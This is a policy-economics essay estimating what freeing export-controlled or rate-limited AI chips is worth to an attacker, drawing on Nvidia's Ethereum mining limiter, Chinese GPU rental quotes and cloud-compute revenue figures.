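Until September 2022, the cryptocurrency Ethereum paid coins to people, called miners, for doing vast numbers of simple calculations, called hashes. Graphics cards were good at this, and gamers complained that they couldn't buy any. In February 2021, Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced that a new card, the RTX 3060, would be limited to mining Ethereum at about half the speed it was capable of. Nvidia also launched a separate line of cards for miners, so it had a commercial reason to sell to gamers and miners separately.

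The first limit was no longer in place by May, according to TweakTown. In *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, Wuebbling explained for Nvidia that the company was bringing it back that month and extending it to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, with a "Lite Hash Rate" label on the box. Cards already bought kept their full speed. The new limit was eventually defeated too.

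Puget Systems' *Lite Hash Rate* (2021) says Nvidia's limit was meant to cut mining speed by about 50% without affecting games or other software. The company, which builds workstations, checked this by testing two RTX 3070s, one with the limit and one without. If the limit worked as intended, removing it added nothing for a gamer and about half of an unlimited card's gross mining income for a miner.

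AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* lists an unlimited RTX 3080 at 98 million hashes a second, so the limit withheld about 49 million. Suppose each million hashes a second earned a steady 8 cents a day, an invented figure. Removing the limit would then add $3.92 a day. The table shows the total over different periods.

| Period of mining after the card is freed | Days | Added income |
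|---|---|---|
| Three years, the working life assumed for an H100 | 1,095 | $4,292 |
| Late May 2021 until Ethereum stopped mining | About 475 | $1,862 |
| Mid-May 2022 until Ethereum stopped mining | About 123 | $482 |

In September 2022 Ethereum changed how it verified transactions and no longer needed miners. After that, freeing a card added no Ethereum income, even though the card worked as well as before. Anyone who had projected a day's income over three years would have overestimated the payoff more than twofold in May 2021 and almost ninefold a year later. Those ratios don't depend on how much the daily income was, but they assume it stayed steady. It probably didn't, since The Block's *Nvidia weakens potential hash rate from GeForce chips to discourage miners* (2021) reports that total miner revenue had reached a record in April 2021, just before the wider limit arrived.

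A mechanism that eventually fails can still keep most of the money from the attacker. A limit that held for its first year would have covered about three-quarters of the days on which a late-May card could have mined Ethereum. If an H100's mechanism holds for the first of three years, the attacker loses that year's rent, worth $10,194 today. That is 37% of the chip's value if rents stay flat and 70% if they fall by 40% a year. Delay is therefore most useful when newer chips are about to make the old ones cheap, and less useful in a shortage like the one in 2026.

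Miners also had substitutes, and added income sets the value of tampering only for someone who can't buy the same income for less. AnandTech thought the best of Nvidia's early mining cards, at 86 million hashes a second, would make financial sense only at around $600. At that price, replacing the 49 million hashes a second missing from a limited RTX 3080 would have cost about $342, plus the electricity for the second card. A miner who could buy the mining card for $600 shouldn't have paid much more than that replacement cost to remove the RTX 3080's limit, even if doing so seemed likely to add thousands of dollars of income over three years.

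AI work differs from mining in two ways that have opposite effects on the value of tampering. The Ethereum network paid for hashes regardless of where the card came from, so a miner could collect the full market income from a freed card on the first day. A company that rents out freed H100s has to find customers who will trust it with their data. But total mining rewards hardly grew when more cards joined, so widespread tampering would have lowered the earnings per hash. If freed cards had raised the total hash rate by 10%, each hash would have earned about 9% less. Freed AI chips also add to supply, but demand for AI computing can grow to absorb some of it.

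Ethereum mining also had an unusually abrupt end, when a single change to the network removed all the income from it. Demand for AI chips comes from thousands of customers with different uses, so it seems unlikely to fall to zero overnight, although the glut of 2024 did bring H100 rents down quickly.

For a while, one could also observe the value of unlocking Nvidia's cards without forecasting income. AnandTech's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070, & 3060* lists original and limited versions of the same models, which buyers could tell apart by their labels. The difference in price between two such cards on the same day is what miners would pay for the missing half of the hash rate, given their expectations about Ethereum's future. If a chip company sold an AI accelerator in governed and ungoverned versions, the gap between their second-hand prices would give designers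 the same kind of evidence, at least in countries where people could legally buy both.

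## Rental prices in China, where the chips are restricted

Someone in Shenzhen with a hundred smuggled H100s can't easily rent them to an American AI lab, and American rules limit what Chinese companies can rent from neoclouds abroad. The chip-hours that tampering unlocks are therefore worth what Chinese customers would pay for them, or what a Chinese provider would charge for equivalent hours. For an attacker in China, *r* in the break-even formula should be the Chinese rental rate.

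The few available quotes for renting an H100 in China, most of them unverified, show no premium, even though the American government has spent four years trying to keep the best chips out of the country. In October 2026 a buyer in Beijing was offering about $2.29 an hour, less than neocloud customers elsewhere were paying.

### The rules in late 2026

Nvidia needs a licence from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to sell the H20, H100, H200 or any Blackwell chip to China. It designed the H20, a much slower Hopper chip, to satisfy earlier limits, but the H20 has also required a licence since April 2025. The Trump administration never agreed to Blackwell sales, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

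Export terms for the H200 eased in January 2026, when BIS replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive, buyers must screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. The rule also covers "similar processors". The H100 is no faster than the H200 and has less memory, so it presumably qualifies.

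These terms no longer matter much in practice. On 17 November Nvidia confirmed that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. It did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing also restricts imports to encourage companies to use Chinese processors. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland.

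Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips in other countries, and in November BIS restricted that too. Its new rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre worldwide that will give companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s or H200s. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), providers already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, which gives them until mid-February 2027. BIS maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited such rentals. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) predicts that this reading will surprise many of the companies involved.

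### What Shanghai Metals Market reports

Most public figures on Chinese rents come from Shanghai Metals Market (SMM), a company that mainly reports metal prices. It has published daily rents for AI servers since July 2026, along with short notes on individual bids and offers. Its chief analyst for computing, Liu Xiaolei, says that transactions are scattered, hardware is inconsistent and prices are opaque, according to Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* (2026).

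In its launch announcement, SMM (2026) describes the index as a blend of actual transactions and public listings, adjusted to a common specification. But it later describes the figures as listing prices and warns that real deals may fall outside the published range. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the index is based on actual transactions.

SMM quotes monthly rent for eight-chip servers. In *H100 rental bidding at 88,000, H20 96G annual lease at 43,000*, SMM converts an H20 lease of 43,000 yuan a month into 7.47 yuan per chip-hour, which implies a 720-hour month (43,000 ÷ (8 × 720) = 7.47). By the same conversion, the H100 bid of 88,000 yuan in that note is 15.28 yuan per chip-hour.

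The table uses an exchange rate of 6.67 yuan to the dollar throughout. That was the rate on 12 November, according to etnet's *《神州經脈》中企傳搶租海外英偉達算力，商業銀行重新「掘金」城投平台* (2026), a Hong Kong news summary. If the October rate differed by 2%, the H100 figure would change by less than five cents.

| Chip and date (2026) | Kind of quote | Yuan per server-month | Yuan per chip-hour | Dollars per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
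| H100, late September | SMM average, Shanghai region | 82,500 | 14.32 | $2.15 |
| H100, 21 September | Offer of four servers for a year | 87,000 | 15.10 | $2.26 |
| H100, 21 September | Request for three months, unfilled | 100,000 | 17.36 | $2.60 |
| H100, October | Bid for 16 to 32 servers | 88,000 | 15.28 | $2.29 |
| H200, September | Buyer's upper limit for up to 10 servers | 134,000 | 23.26 | $3.49 |
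| H200, early October | Offer of 64 servers for five years | 132,000 | 22.92 | $3.44 |
| H20, October | Offer of two servers for a year | 43,000 | 7.47 | $1.12 |
| A100 (80 GB), early October | SMM average, Shanghai region | 39,000 | 6.77 | $1.02 |

None of these is a confirmed transaction. The 88,000-yuan bid was 1,000 yuan above the top of SMM's published ranges, and all 19 of its indexes stayed flat that day. The H200 budget is slightly better evidence because a provider in northern China told SMM it could work with that price.

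The unfilled request may be the most informative line in the table. SMM's *H100 long-term contract at 87,000, 910C first quoted at 66,000* reports that a customer was willing to pay 100,000 yuan a month for three months but found nobody with servers to rent. An hour of short-term H100 rental was therefore worth at least $2.60 to that customer, more than any of the H100 offers or averages in the table.

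Other quotes are hard to reconcile. In August, SMM (2026) reported that six B200 servers were for sale, already leased out at 100,000 yuan a month each. SMM's *H200 price rises to 140,000 yuan/month* reported that a provider was asking 140,000 yuan a month for an H200 server that same month, although the H200 is older and slower. The B200 tenant had probably signed before rents rose.

Brokers make the quotes even less reliable. *倒卖B300* (2026), a report by the Chinese business magazine 财经杂志 on the trade in smuggled Blackwell servers, follows a trader who spent two months looking for stock without closing a deal. He once joined 40 or 50 people outside a Shenzhen hotel where the owner of some servers was supposedly staying, and everyone he asked was another middleman. The report is about sales, but in a rental market that relies on the same sort of brokers, several quotes could easily be for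 the same server, or for servers that don't exist.

SMM's composite index was 16.535 yuan ($2.48) per chip-hour on 20 November. The index converts the rents of several chips, including the H20 and Huawei's processors, into the price of an H100's worth of computing. It was higher than the October bid, but H100 rents may not have risen, because the other chips raise the index if they cost more than an H100 for the same computing. SMM (2026) warns that the index is not the transaction price of any single chip.

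### Comparison with rents elsewhere

In mid-October, completed neocloud rentals of the H100 averaged $2.74 an hour on the index that EconoTimes cited, so the Beijing bid was 16% lower. One-year contracts would be a better comparison, but SemiAnalysis' midpoint for them, $2.40, is from April. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* cites Silicon Data figures showing that one-year B200 contracts rose 22% between May and November, and that older chips such as the H100 rose by clearly less. If the H100's contract rate rose by 0% to 22% after April, it was $2.40 to $2.93 in October, and the Beijing bid was 5% to 22% below it.

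Differences in rental terms could account for much of this gap. SMM's composite includes value-added tax, and the bid may too. At a tax rate of 6%, for example, the provider would keep only $2.16 of the $2.29. But SMM's standard specification excludes operations and maintenance, which many neocloud customers get as part of the price. The quotes rule out a large Chinese premium on small lots of H100s, but they don't establish a discount.

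Using the Chinese rental rate instead of the foreign one moderately lowers the estimate of what an attacker earns by freeing one H100. If the chip is rented 80% of the time and costs $0.60 an hour to run, it nets $10,792 a year at the Beijing bid and $13,946 at the foreign rate of $2.74 an hour. A designer who used the foreign rate would set the target somewhat too high, which is safer than setting it too low.

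The H200's contract price seems to be slightly higher in China than outside it. The five-year Chinese lease in the table costs $3.44 an hour. Nebius charged $5.40 in October, but that was an on-demand rate. For the H100, Nebius charged $4.50 on demand, while contract customers paid $2.74. If the H200's contract rate was the same fraction of Nebius' on-demand price, it was about $3.29.

Nvidia made the H20 for China, so it has no obvious foreign counterpart. Its peak speed is 148 trillion operations a second, 15% of the H100's, but it rents for almost half the H100's price. That makes it more than three times as expensive per operation at peak speed. Customers presumably pay for its 96 gigabytes of fast memory, as they seem to with the H200.

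### What has changed since 2024

In 2024 the Financial Times reported that small Chinese cloud companies were renting out servers with eight A100s for about $6 an hour, compared with about $10 in the United States. The Chinese price works out to about $0.75 per chip-hour against $1.25, or 40% less. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s AI Chip Renting Services In China Are Much Cheaper*, which relays the report, gives the difference as around 50%.

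That discount appeared during the worldwide glut of 2024. The comparison was also between small Chinese companies and American providers whose size Wccftech doesn't mention, and small companies tend to charge less in any country.

By October 2026, SMM's average for an 80-gigabyte A100 server was $8.12 an hour, 35% more than the 2024 figure. The comparison assumes that the earlier servers also had 80-gigabyte chips. Servers with 40-gigabyte chips rented for only 7,000 to 10,000 yuan a month in September, or about $1.46 to $2.08 an hour, according to SMM's *Monthly rental of Atlas 300V full system in South China*.

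So the old report is probably accurate for its time but outdated for late 2026. Chinese customers no longer have a clear surplus of Nvidia chips to choose from, and the H100 quotes are close to foreign contract rates.

### Nvidia's downgraded chips

Chinese rental prices also give some evidence of how much customers pay for fast links between chips, on which prices elsewhere were inconclusive. Before October 2023, Nvidia sold China versions of the A100 and H100, called the A800 and H800, that did AI arithmetic at the same speed but had slower links. The H800's links ran at less than half the speed of the H100's, and the A800's at two-thirds the speed of the A100's. BIS then restricted both chips, but owners still rent them out.

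The H800 was renting for less than the H100 in September. SMM's *H100 Western Average Price Rises, A100 Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei Adjusted Upward* gives average monthly rents of 71,250 yuan for an H800 server around Beijing and 81,000 yuan for an H100 server in western China, a difference of $0.25 per chip-hour. Two one-year offers from 21 September, at 69,000 yuan a month for the H800 and 87,000 for the H100, differ by $0.47 per chip-hour. At 80% use, these gaps come to roughly $1,800 to $3,300 per chip a year.

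The A800 and A100 can be compared more closely because SMM gives prices for both in the same regions. Their rents differed by 500 yuan a month around Beijing and 2,000 around Chengdu and Chongqing, or between one and five cents per chip-hour, so slower links hardly affect the rent of the older chip.

These limits apply to links within a server, but a cluster limit on a governed chip would mainly restrict links between servers. The figures are therefore only a rough guide to the value of defeating a cluster limit. They also reflect the typical tenant, who rents a few servers, rather than someone training a large model.

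### Why a restricted market may show no premium

Rental prices depend on the supply of chips already in the country and the demand for them. Export controls make new chips harder to get, but owners of existing chips still have the same bills and still want to keep their chips rented out. If enough chips arrived before the controls tightened, their owners can undercut one another for years.

China had a large stock of A800s and H800s that came in legally, and some are in substantial clusters. According to Baptista's *Factbox-China's $3 billion-plus pipeline of Nvidia-powered AI data centres*, the city of Wuxi put one with H800s into operation by March 2025, and a company in Fujian built another. A customer had agreed to pay up to 759 million yuan for computing from the Fujian company's venture, but the contract ended early. When that happens, the owner has to find another tenant, and SMM found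 that the H800 was the only Nvidia H-series chip whose rent was steadily falling.

Smuggling has added to the supply. A Chinese start-up founder estimated in 2024 that the country had more than 100,000 H100s, a figure repeated in TweakTown's *China has 'renting services' for NVIDIA AI GPUs, cheaper than the US*. The estimate is impossible to check. The holder of a smuggled chip in China has few other places to rent it out, and has a reason to earn the money back quickly. Several large internet companies also received licensed imports of about 10,000 H200s each in the months before November. These companies probably use the chips themselves, but that leaves fewer of them bidding for rented ones.

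Some customers can use Chinese-made chips instead. In July a server with eight of Huawei's 910B chips rented for 13,500 to 15,000 yuan a month, according to SMM's *Huawei 910B2 Exit Dilemma* (2026). That is $0.35 to $0.39 per chip-hour, less than a fifth of the H100's rent, so most customers evidently don't consider the two interchangeable. The newer 910C is priced closer to Nvidia's chips, with one provider in September asking 66,000 yuan a month for a 910C server, almost as much as for an H800 server.

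For most of 2026, the option to rent abroad also limited what Chinese providers could charge. A company that could rent an H100 in Malaysia for $2.74 had no reason to pay $5 for one in Shanghai unless its data had to stay in China. The November rule weakens that limit for large customers. SMM's H100 quotes from September and October predate the rule.

Subsidies may lower or raise rents. A university in north-western China charged 1.2 yuan an hour for an RTX 4090, a gaming card that people also use for AI, while a commercial platform charged 1.92 yuan. SMM attributes such gaps partly to subsidies and advises against comparing the two kinds of price directly. Hubei province instead gives customers vouchers, which reduce what they pay but also increase demand, and so may raise the quoted rent.

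Some chips rent cheaply because of how or where their owners installed them. In late September, an H200 server made with plug-in cards, which usually have slower links, was offered at 98,000 yuan a month, well below the 134,000-yuan budget for the version with the fastest links. SMM's *Indexes Edge Up for Two Cards; H200 Rental at 98,000* places the cheaper servers in Qinghai and Harbin, far from most customers. In Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026), Zheng Zheng, an executive at a Shanghai network company, says that surplus and shortage exist at the same time because places with cheap power lack customers, chips sit idle outside peak hours, and training needs large clusters while inference needs small groups of chips. Idle servers in the wrong place can therefore lower the average rent even if they are of no use to a customer who needs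 a cluster.

### Why this says little about large clusters

O'Gara and colleagues give the example of a frontier developer's training fleet of more than 100,000 H100s, or 12,500 servers. The largest lot of H100s offered for rent in SMM's September and October notes was 128 servers, or 1,024 chips, which the provider would rent only as a whole and for five years. Most of the other rental lots were far smaller, and the $2.29 bid was for at most 32 servers.

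Even a thousand chips seems to have been an unusual request. In July two buyers each asked for 128 H100 servers, and suppliers doubted the requests were genuine, according to SMM's *Two buyers each seek 128 H100 units; suppliers question authenticity*. If demand on that scale rarely reaches the open market, published rents can't reflect it. Customers who need large clusters either build their own or go without, so there are no rental quotes for them.

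Chinese construction plans suggest plenty of demand for restricted chips, but they don't show that the chips are available. Baptista describes a Reuters review that found more than $3 billion of Chinese projects that rely on restricted Nvidia processors. One in Gansu is to have about 3,072 of them, and the proposal for one in Inner Mongolia includes 625 H200 servers, or about 5,000 chips. The Gansu tender documents don't show whether any processors have arrived. Shenzhen University awarded a contract for three H100s in September, and Northwestern Polytechnical University bought two H200s in October.

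Anyone who wants more chips than existing owners in China will rent out has to import them. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reports that these servers sell there for five to six times the American price. Rents for small lots of older chips can stay close to foreign rates even when adding capacity costs far more than it does abroad.

Early signs suggest that rents for the newest chips are also diverging between China and other countries. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026), which relays a South China Morning Post report, cites one reseller who said B300 rents in China had risen almost 10% since mid-November and another who said he had none left to rent. It gives no Chinese rent in yuan, so the size of any premium is unknown. Outside China, the B300's rental price on one index fell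 from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* links the fall to Asian data centres that had expected Chinese customers and were looking for American ones instead.

Under the November rule, a foreign data centre can still give Chinese companies access to a few hundred H100s without crossing the threshold, so renting abroad may continue to hold down Chinese rents for small lots. That exemption does not help a company that needs 10,000 chips in one cluster. SMM's quotes could stay near the world rate because small customers can use foreign chips and large customers are absent from the market, even as a working cluster of restricted chips became steadily harder to obtain.

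## Whether an attacker would pay more than the market rate

A Chinese company that cannot rent a large cluster anywhere might pay far more for an hour on one than any published rent, but a Texan company that can order the same cluster from several neoclouds would not. The argument from rental prices does not reflect this difference, because its second premise is that every freed hour is worth the market rate.

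There are arguments both that no attacker gains more than the market rate from an hour of chip use and that no attacker gains less. If both were sound, every attacker would gain exactly the market rate, as some do.

### The ceiling argument

The ceiling argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The attacker can rent computing equal to what the freed chips would provide.
2. Rented computing would serve the attacker's purpose just as well.
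3. Enough of it is for sale at the market rate.
4. So tampering saves the attacker only the rent, and a freed hour is worth at most the market rate.

If the premises are true, the value of freeing a chip doesn't depend on how profitable the attacker's work is. A company that earns $50 from an hour on an H100 and can rent one for $2.35 an hour gains only $2.35 an hour by freeing a chip, because it could have earned the $50 on a rented one.

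The most a company would pay may be even lower if it is also free to buy chips. *Beyond Benchmarks* estimates that an A800 costs its owner about $0.79 an hour, while large cloud companies charged $2.82 to $5.64 for comparable computing. The owner's figure excludes the server, networking and staff, and assumes the chip is never idle. At 70% use, it rises to $1.13. Even so, a company that has steady work and is allowed to buy chips should compare tampering with the cheaper of renting and buying.

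### Customers whom providers turn away

The first premise fails for anyone who can't get past a provider's checks. Ansari describes proposals to require cloud companies to establish who ultimately owns a customer, who runs it and what it wants the computing for. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, notes that applicants for American licences to export H200s must already disclose prospective remote users. It also describes the Remote Access Security Act, which had passed the House by February 2026 and would extend export-control law to cloud computing. BIS's November threshold of about 750 H100s now limits what Chinese companies can rent abroad.

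A defender of the ceiling can reply that checks make renting more expensive but not impossible. Tang and Tran cite reports that actors linked to China used intermediaries to hide their identity when renting chips. A customer can also spread a job over many small rentals, each below the threshold. Some members of the institute's working group thought that if about ten clusters could share a sensitive job, regulators might have to set their thresholds ten times lower to catch it. If renting through a front company cost 50% more than the market rate of $2.35, the ceiling would rise to $3.53, still far below $50. The 50% is only an example, since Tang and Tran don't estimate what barred companies pay.

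The reply works best for jobs that divide easily, because ten small rentals in ten places are a poor substitute for one fast cluster. A provider that discovers who the real customer is can also cut off access at once. Tang and Tran expect that tighter cloud rules would push some companies towards buying hardware, including smuggled hardware. Each rule that makes renting harder therefore makes a chip freed from its controls more valuable to the companies that can no longer rent, so chip designers have to make the mechanism on the chip stronger.

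Some of those companies can still buy what the chips produce. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a system that runs the Chinese company DeepSeek's openly available models on 96 H100s. Each eight-chip server generating answers produced 22,300 tokens a second, or about 10 million an hour per chip. LMSYS put the cost at $0.20 per million output tokens, about a fifth of what DeepSeek charged. Buying 10 million tokens from DeepSeek would therefore have cost about $10, so a company that wanted only those tokens should not have paid more than that to use a chip for an hour. This ceiling does not apply to a company that wants to train a model or keep its prompts private.

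### What a cloud provider can see

A customer with something to hide may avoid renting even from a provider that would accept them. According to Ansari, providers record, for billing alone, which chips a customer uses, for how long, how the chips connect, and how much power and bandwidth they draw. Software that looks for patterns in such data has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, though nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. Confidential computing, which protects a customer's data while the chip works on it, hides the content of a job but not its size. It also generally isn't designed to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, which the provider could attempt because it houses the machine.

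An attacker who runs freed chips stays out of a cloud provider's records, but the electricity company can see their power use, and satellites can perhaps detect their heat. A thousand H100s can draw 1.275 megawatts, or 30,600 kilowatt-hours a day, more than eight times the daily energy used to train BLOOM, a large open language model from 2022. Ansari notes that infrared imaging can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat, although power use alone can't distinguish AI from weather simulation or other heavy computing.

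Renting can also help an attacker avoid notice. A RAND model that Ansari cites suggests that BLOOM's training, about 5.8 × 10²³ operations, could in theory be hidden by splitting it into 58 jobs of 10²² operations each. Ansari expects such splitting to be hard to detect unless providers share information. So the second premise fails only for attackers who distrust providers in general, or whose work needs a single large cluster that a provider would notice.

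### When a listed price doesn't buy a chip

The third premise was false for much of early 2026. By March the shortage had spread to contracts of every length, according to SemiAnalysis. *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI* (Tunguz, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the neocloud CoreWeave raised its prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at the time that the company was giving up projects because it lacked computing power.

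For customers who couldn't get chips at the going price, the shortage raised the payoff from tampering in two ways.

- **Waiting.** Take a company for which an hour is worth $5 and which, in March, would have had to wait six months for a rented chip. A freed chip gives it hours worth $5 during the wait and saves it $2.35 an hour afterwards, which averages about $3.68 over the year.
- **Long commitments.** A company that needs chips for one year but must sign for three pays $7.05 for each hour it needs, if it can do nothing with the other two years. If it can sublet those years at half price, it pays $4.70.

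Both effects raise the payoff only up to a limit. The waiting company gains the full $5 only until its rented chips arrive, so a longer wait would raise its average gain towards $5 but not above it.

A customer with enough money could still get a large cluster. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, reports in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. If the full $15 billion paid for Colossus 1 alone, the price would be $5.71 an hour for each H100's worth of computing power. The true price is lower because part of the money pays for chips in Colossus 2, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

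So a weaker form of the ceiling argument still holds. Some rent would have secured a huge cluster in the middle of a shortage, but it was probably well above the one-year index. The relevant market rate is the price at which the attacker could get as much computing as they needed, when they needed it, and an index may not include that price.

### The floor argument

The opposite argument starts from what prices measure:

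1. The market rate is what an hour is worth to the marginal buyer, meaning the customer who would drop out if the price rose slightly.
2. Other customers value the hour more.
3. Someone who goes to the trouble of tampering is unlikely to be the marginal buyer.
4. So a freed hour is worth at least the market rate to the attacker, and perhaps several times as much.

Suppose four H100s are for rent and five customers would pay up to $12, $8, $5, $3 and $2 an hour. The price must settle between $2 and $3, because at any lower price all five customers want a chip and at any higher price at least one chip sits idle. The four customers who get a chip would pay up to $7 an hour on average. An analyst who sees only a price of $2.50 learns roughly what an hour is worth to the fourth and fifth customers, but can't tell that the first would pay $12.

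People often cite figures that DeepSeek published in 2025 as evidence that real customers differ this much. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 an hour for each H800 running its V3 and R1 models, which came to $87,072 a day. It put theoretical revenue for the same day at $562,027, according to *China’s DeepSeek claims theoretical cost-profit ratio of 545% per day* (Baptista).

Dividing the cost by the assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour gives 43,536 chip-hours, or an average of 1,814 chips running all day. The theoretical revenue of $562,027 was therefore $12.91 per chip-hour, almost six and a half times the assumed rent.

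DeepSeek warned that its "actual revenue is substantially lower". Its theoretical figure doesn't account for V3's lower price compared with R1, free use of the website and app, or off-peak discounts for developers. The $2 is also an assumption, not an actual bill. The 545% is profit as a share of cost. As a share of revenue, the theoretical profit is 85%, so The Decoder is wrong to call 545% a profit margin.

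The technical side of the claim is better supported. DeepSeek's models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens on the day it measured, according to The Decoder. LMSYS came close to the same speed with its own software. At LMSYS's speed and DeepSeek's price, an H100 generating answers continuously would have produced about $10 of output an hour. That figure leaves out the chips that read the prompts and the fees for reading them, so its closeness to $12.91 is partly luck. But it makes revenue of several times the rent plausible for an hour in which every token is sold.

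### Average revenue is not marginal value

DeepSeek's $12.91 is an average over hours in which its chips had work to do. An attacker who frees one more chip gains only what an extra hour of chip time would earn, which could be much less. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek used all its servers to answer customers during the day and moved some to research and training at night, when demand fell. At night, another chip for answering customers would have earned nothing.

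If the next hour was worth $12.91, DeepSeek should have rented more chips at $2 an hour until the revenue from an extra hour fell to about $2. Either it had already reached that point, or something stopped it from renting more. In the first case, the marginal hour was worth the market rate, however large the average. In the second, the floor argument is right about DeepSeek, but only because the first or third premise of the ceiling argument is false for it. The second case is plausible for a Chinese company under American export controls.

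High revenue per hour also attracts competition. DeepSeek's models are free to download, so a rival with LMSYS's costs could undercut DeepSeek and still make money. If DeepSeek's theoretical revenue had fallen in proportion to OpenRouter's average token price between January 2025 and September 2026, and its chips had become no more productive, each chip would have earned $2.35 an hour. Better software has surely raised the output of each chip since then, and OpenRouter's average covers many different models, so the $2.35 figure is only a reason not to project $12.91 forward.

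### Revenue per accelerator-hour in 2026

Estimates for the two largest independent AI developers are closer to the market rate. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s and Anthropic 1 million or more, though the Anthropic figure is less certain. The OpenAI figure is based on the company's disclosures of its electrical capacity, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives as 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

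AI After Hours' *OpenAI vs Anthropic*, a newsletter article, gives annualised revenue in April 2026 as $24 billion for OpenAI and $30 billion for Anthropic. Spread over every hour of the year, that is

- $24 billion ÷ (1.7 million × 8,760) = $1.61 per hour for OpenAI
- $30 billion ÷ (1 million × 8,760) = $3.42 per hour for Anthropic.

Both figures are too high, because they divide April's revenue by December's computing. Epoch AI expects the two companies' computing to grow about fourfold in 2026. At that pace, it would have grown 59% by April, and the revenue per hour would be $1.02 for OpenAI and $2.16 for Anthropic.

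OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, according to media reports cited by Epoch AI. If its computing capacity grew steadily from 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents over the year, it averaged 1.05 million, and each H100-equivalent cost $1.74 per hour. OpenAI therefore probably earned less from an average H100-equivalent hour than it paid for it.

Tunguz's *Revenue per Megawatt* reports a much higher figure, $50 million of revenue per megawatt in 2026, against a computing cost of $10 million to $15 million. At 1.275 kilowatts per H100, the revenue is $7.28 per chip-hour and the cost is $1.46 to $2.18. Tunguz doesn't appear to count computing used for training, since he lists training runs among the expenses that come out of the margin between revenue and computing cost.

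| Estimate | Computing that it covers | Revenue per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 2025 (theoretical) | Answering customers | $12.91 |
| Tunguz, 2026 | Probably answering customers | $7.28 |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Research, training and answering customers | $2.16 to $3.42 |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Research, training and answering customers | $1.02 to $1.61 |

(DeepSeek's figure is for an H800, which does AI arithmetic as fast as an H100.)

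Most of the gap between the top and bottom of the table reflects the cost of developing a model that people will pay for. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* confirms that its estimates include all the computing the developers use for research, training and inference. An hour of chip time spent serving Claude's customers may well bring in $7, but Anthropic had to spend many other hours developing the model. Tunguz puts Anthropic's operating profit in its first profitable quarter at $559 million on revenue of $10.9 billion, or 5%.

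An attacker who frees a rack of H100s gains chips, but not a popular model or customers. Running a free model, it would sell tokens that anyone can produce, so its revenue would tend towards the cost of renting the chips. A company that already has a popular model and unmet demand could earn several times the rent from an extra hour of chip time. But such a company usually has the money and standing to rent chips, so the market rate would still limit what it would pay to free them.

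The floor argument can also fail when an attacker has no good use for the chips. Such an attacker values an hour at the market rate only if it can rent the chips out at that rate. A smuggler may have to accept $1.50 an hour, and an attacker who can neither use the chips nor find a customer gains nothing.

### How the two arguments fit together

Three amounts decide what a freed hour is worth to an attacker. Let

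- *V* be what the attacker would earn or otherwise gain by using the hour
- *R* be the price of the cheapest substitute that the attacker can get and that would do the job
- *S* be what the attacker could get by renting the hour out to someone else.

An attacker who uses the hour gains *V* or *R*, whichever is smaller. If the substitute costs less than *V*, the attacker would have bought it anyway and saves *R*. If it costs more, the attacker would have gone without and gains *V*. The attacker can also rent the hour out for *S*, and will do so if that pays better. The gain before running costs is therefore

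max(*S*, min(*V*, *R*)).

The table shows this calculation for five attackers. All the values of *V* are invented, as are the 50% markup for a front company and the $1.50 that a disreputable provider can charge.

| Attacker | *V* | *R* | *S* | Gain per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free to rent, with very profitable work | $12.00 | $2.35 | $2.35 | $2.35 |
| Free to rent, with little work | $1.00 | $2.35 | $2.35 | $2.35 |
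| Able to rent only through a front company | $12.00 | $3.53 | $1.50 | $3.53 |
| Unable to rent at all, with very profitable work | $12.00 | None | $1.50 | $12.00 |
| Unable to rent at all, with little work | $1.00 | None | $1.50 | $1.50 |

In the first two rows, the market rate equals the attacker's gain, even though one attacker's work is worth twelve times the other's. An attacker who can rent chips and rent them out at the same price always gains exactly that price. *V* matters only in the last two rows, where *R* does not exist.

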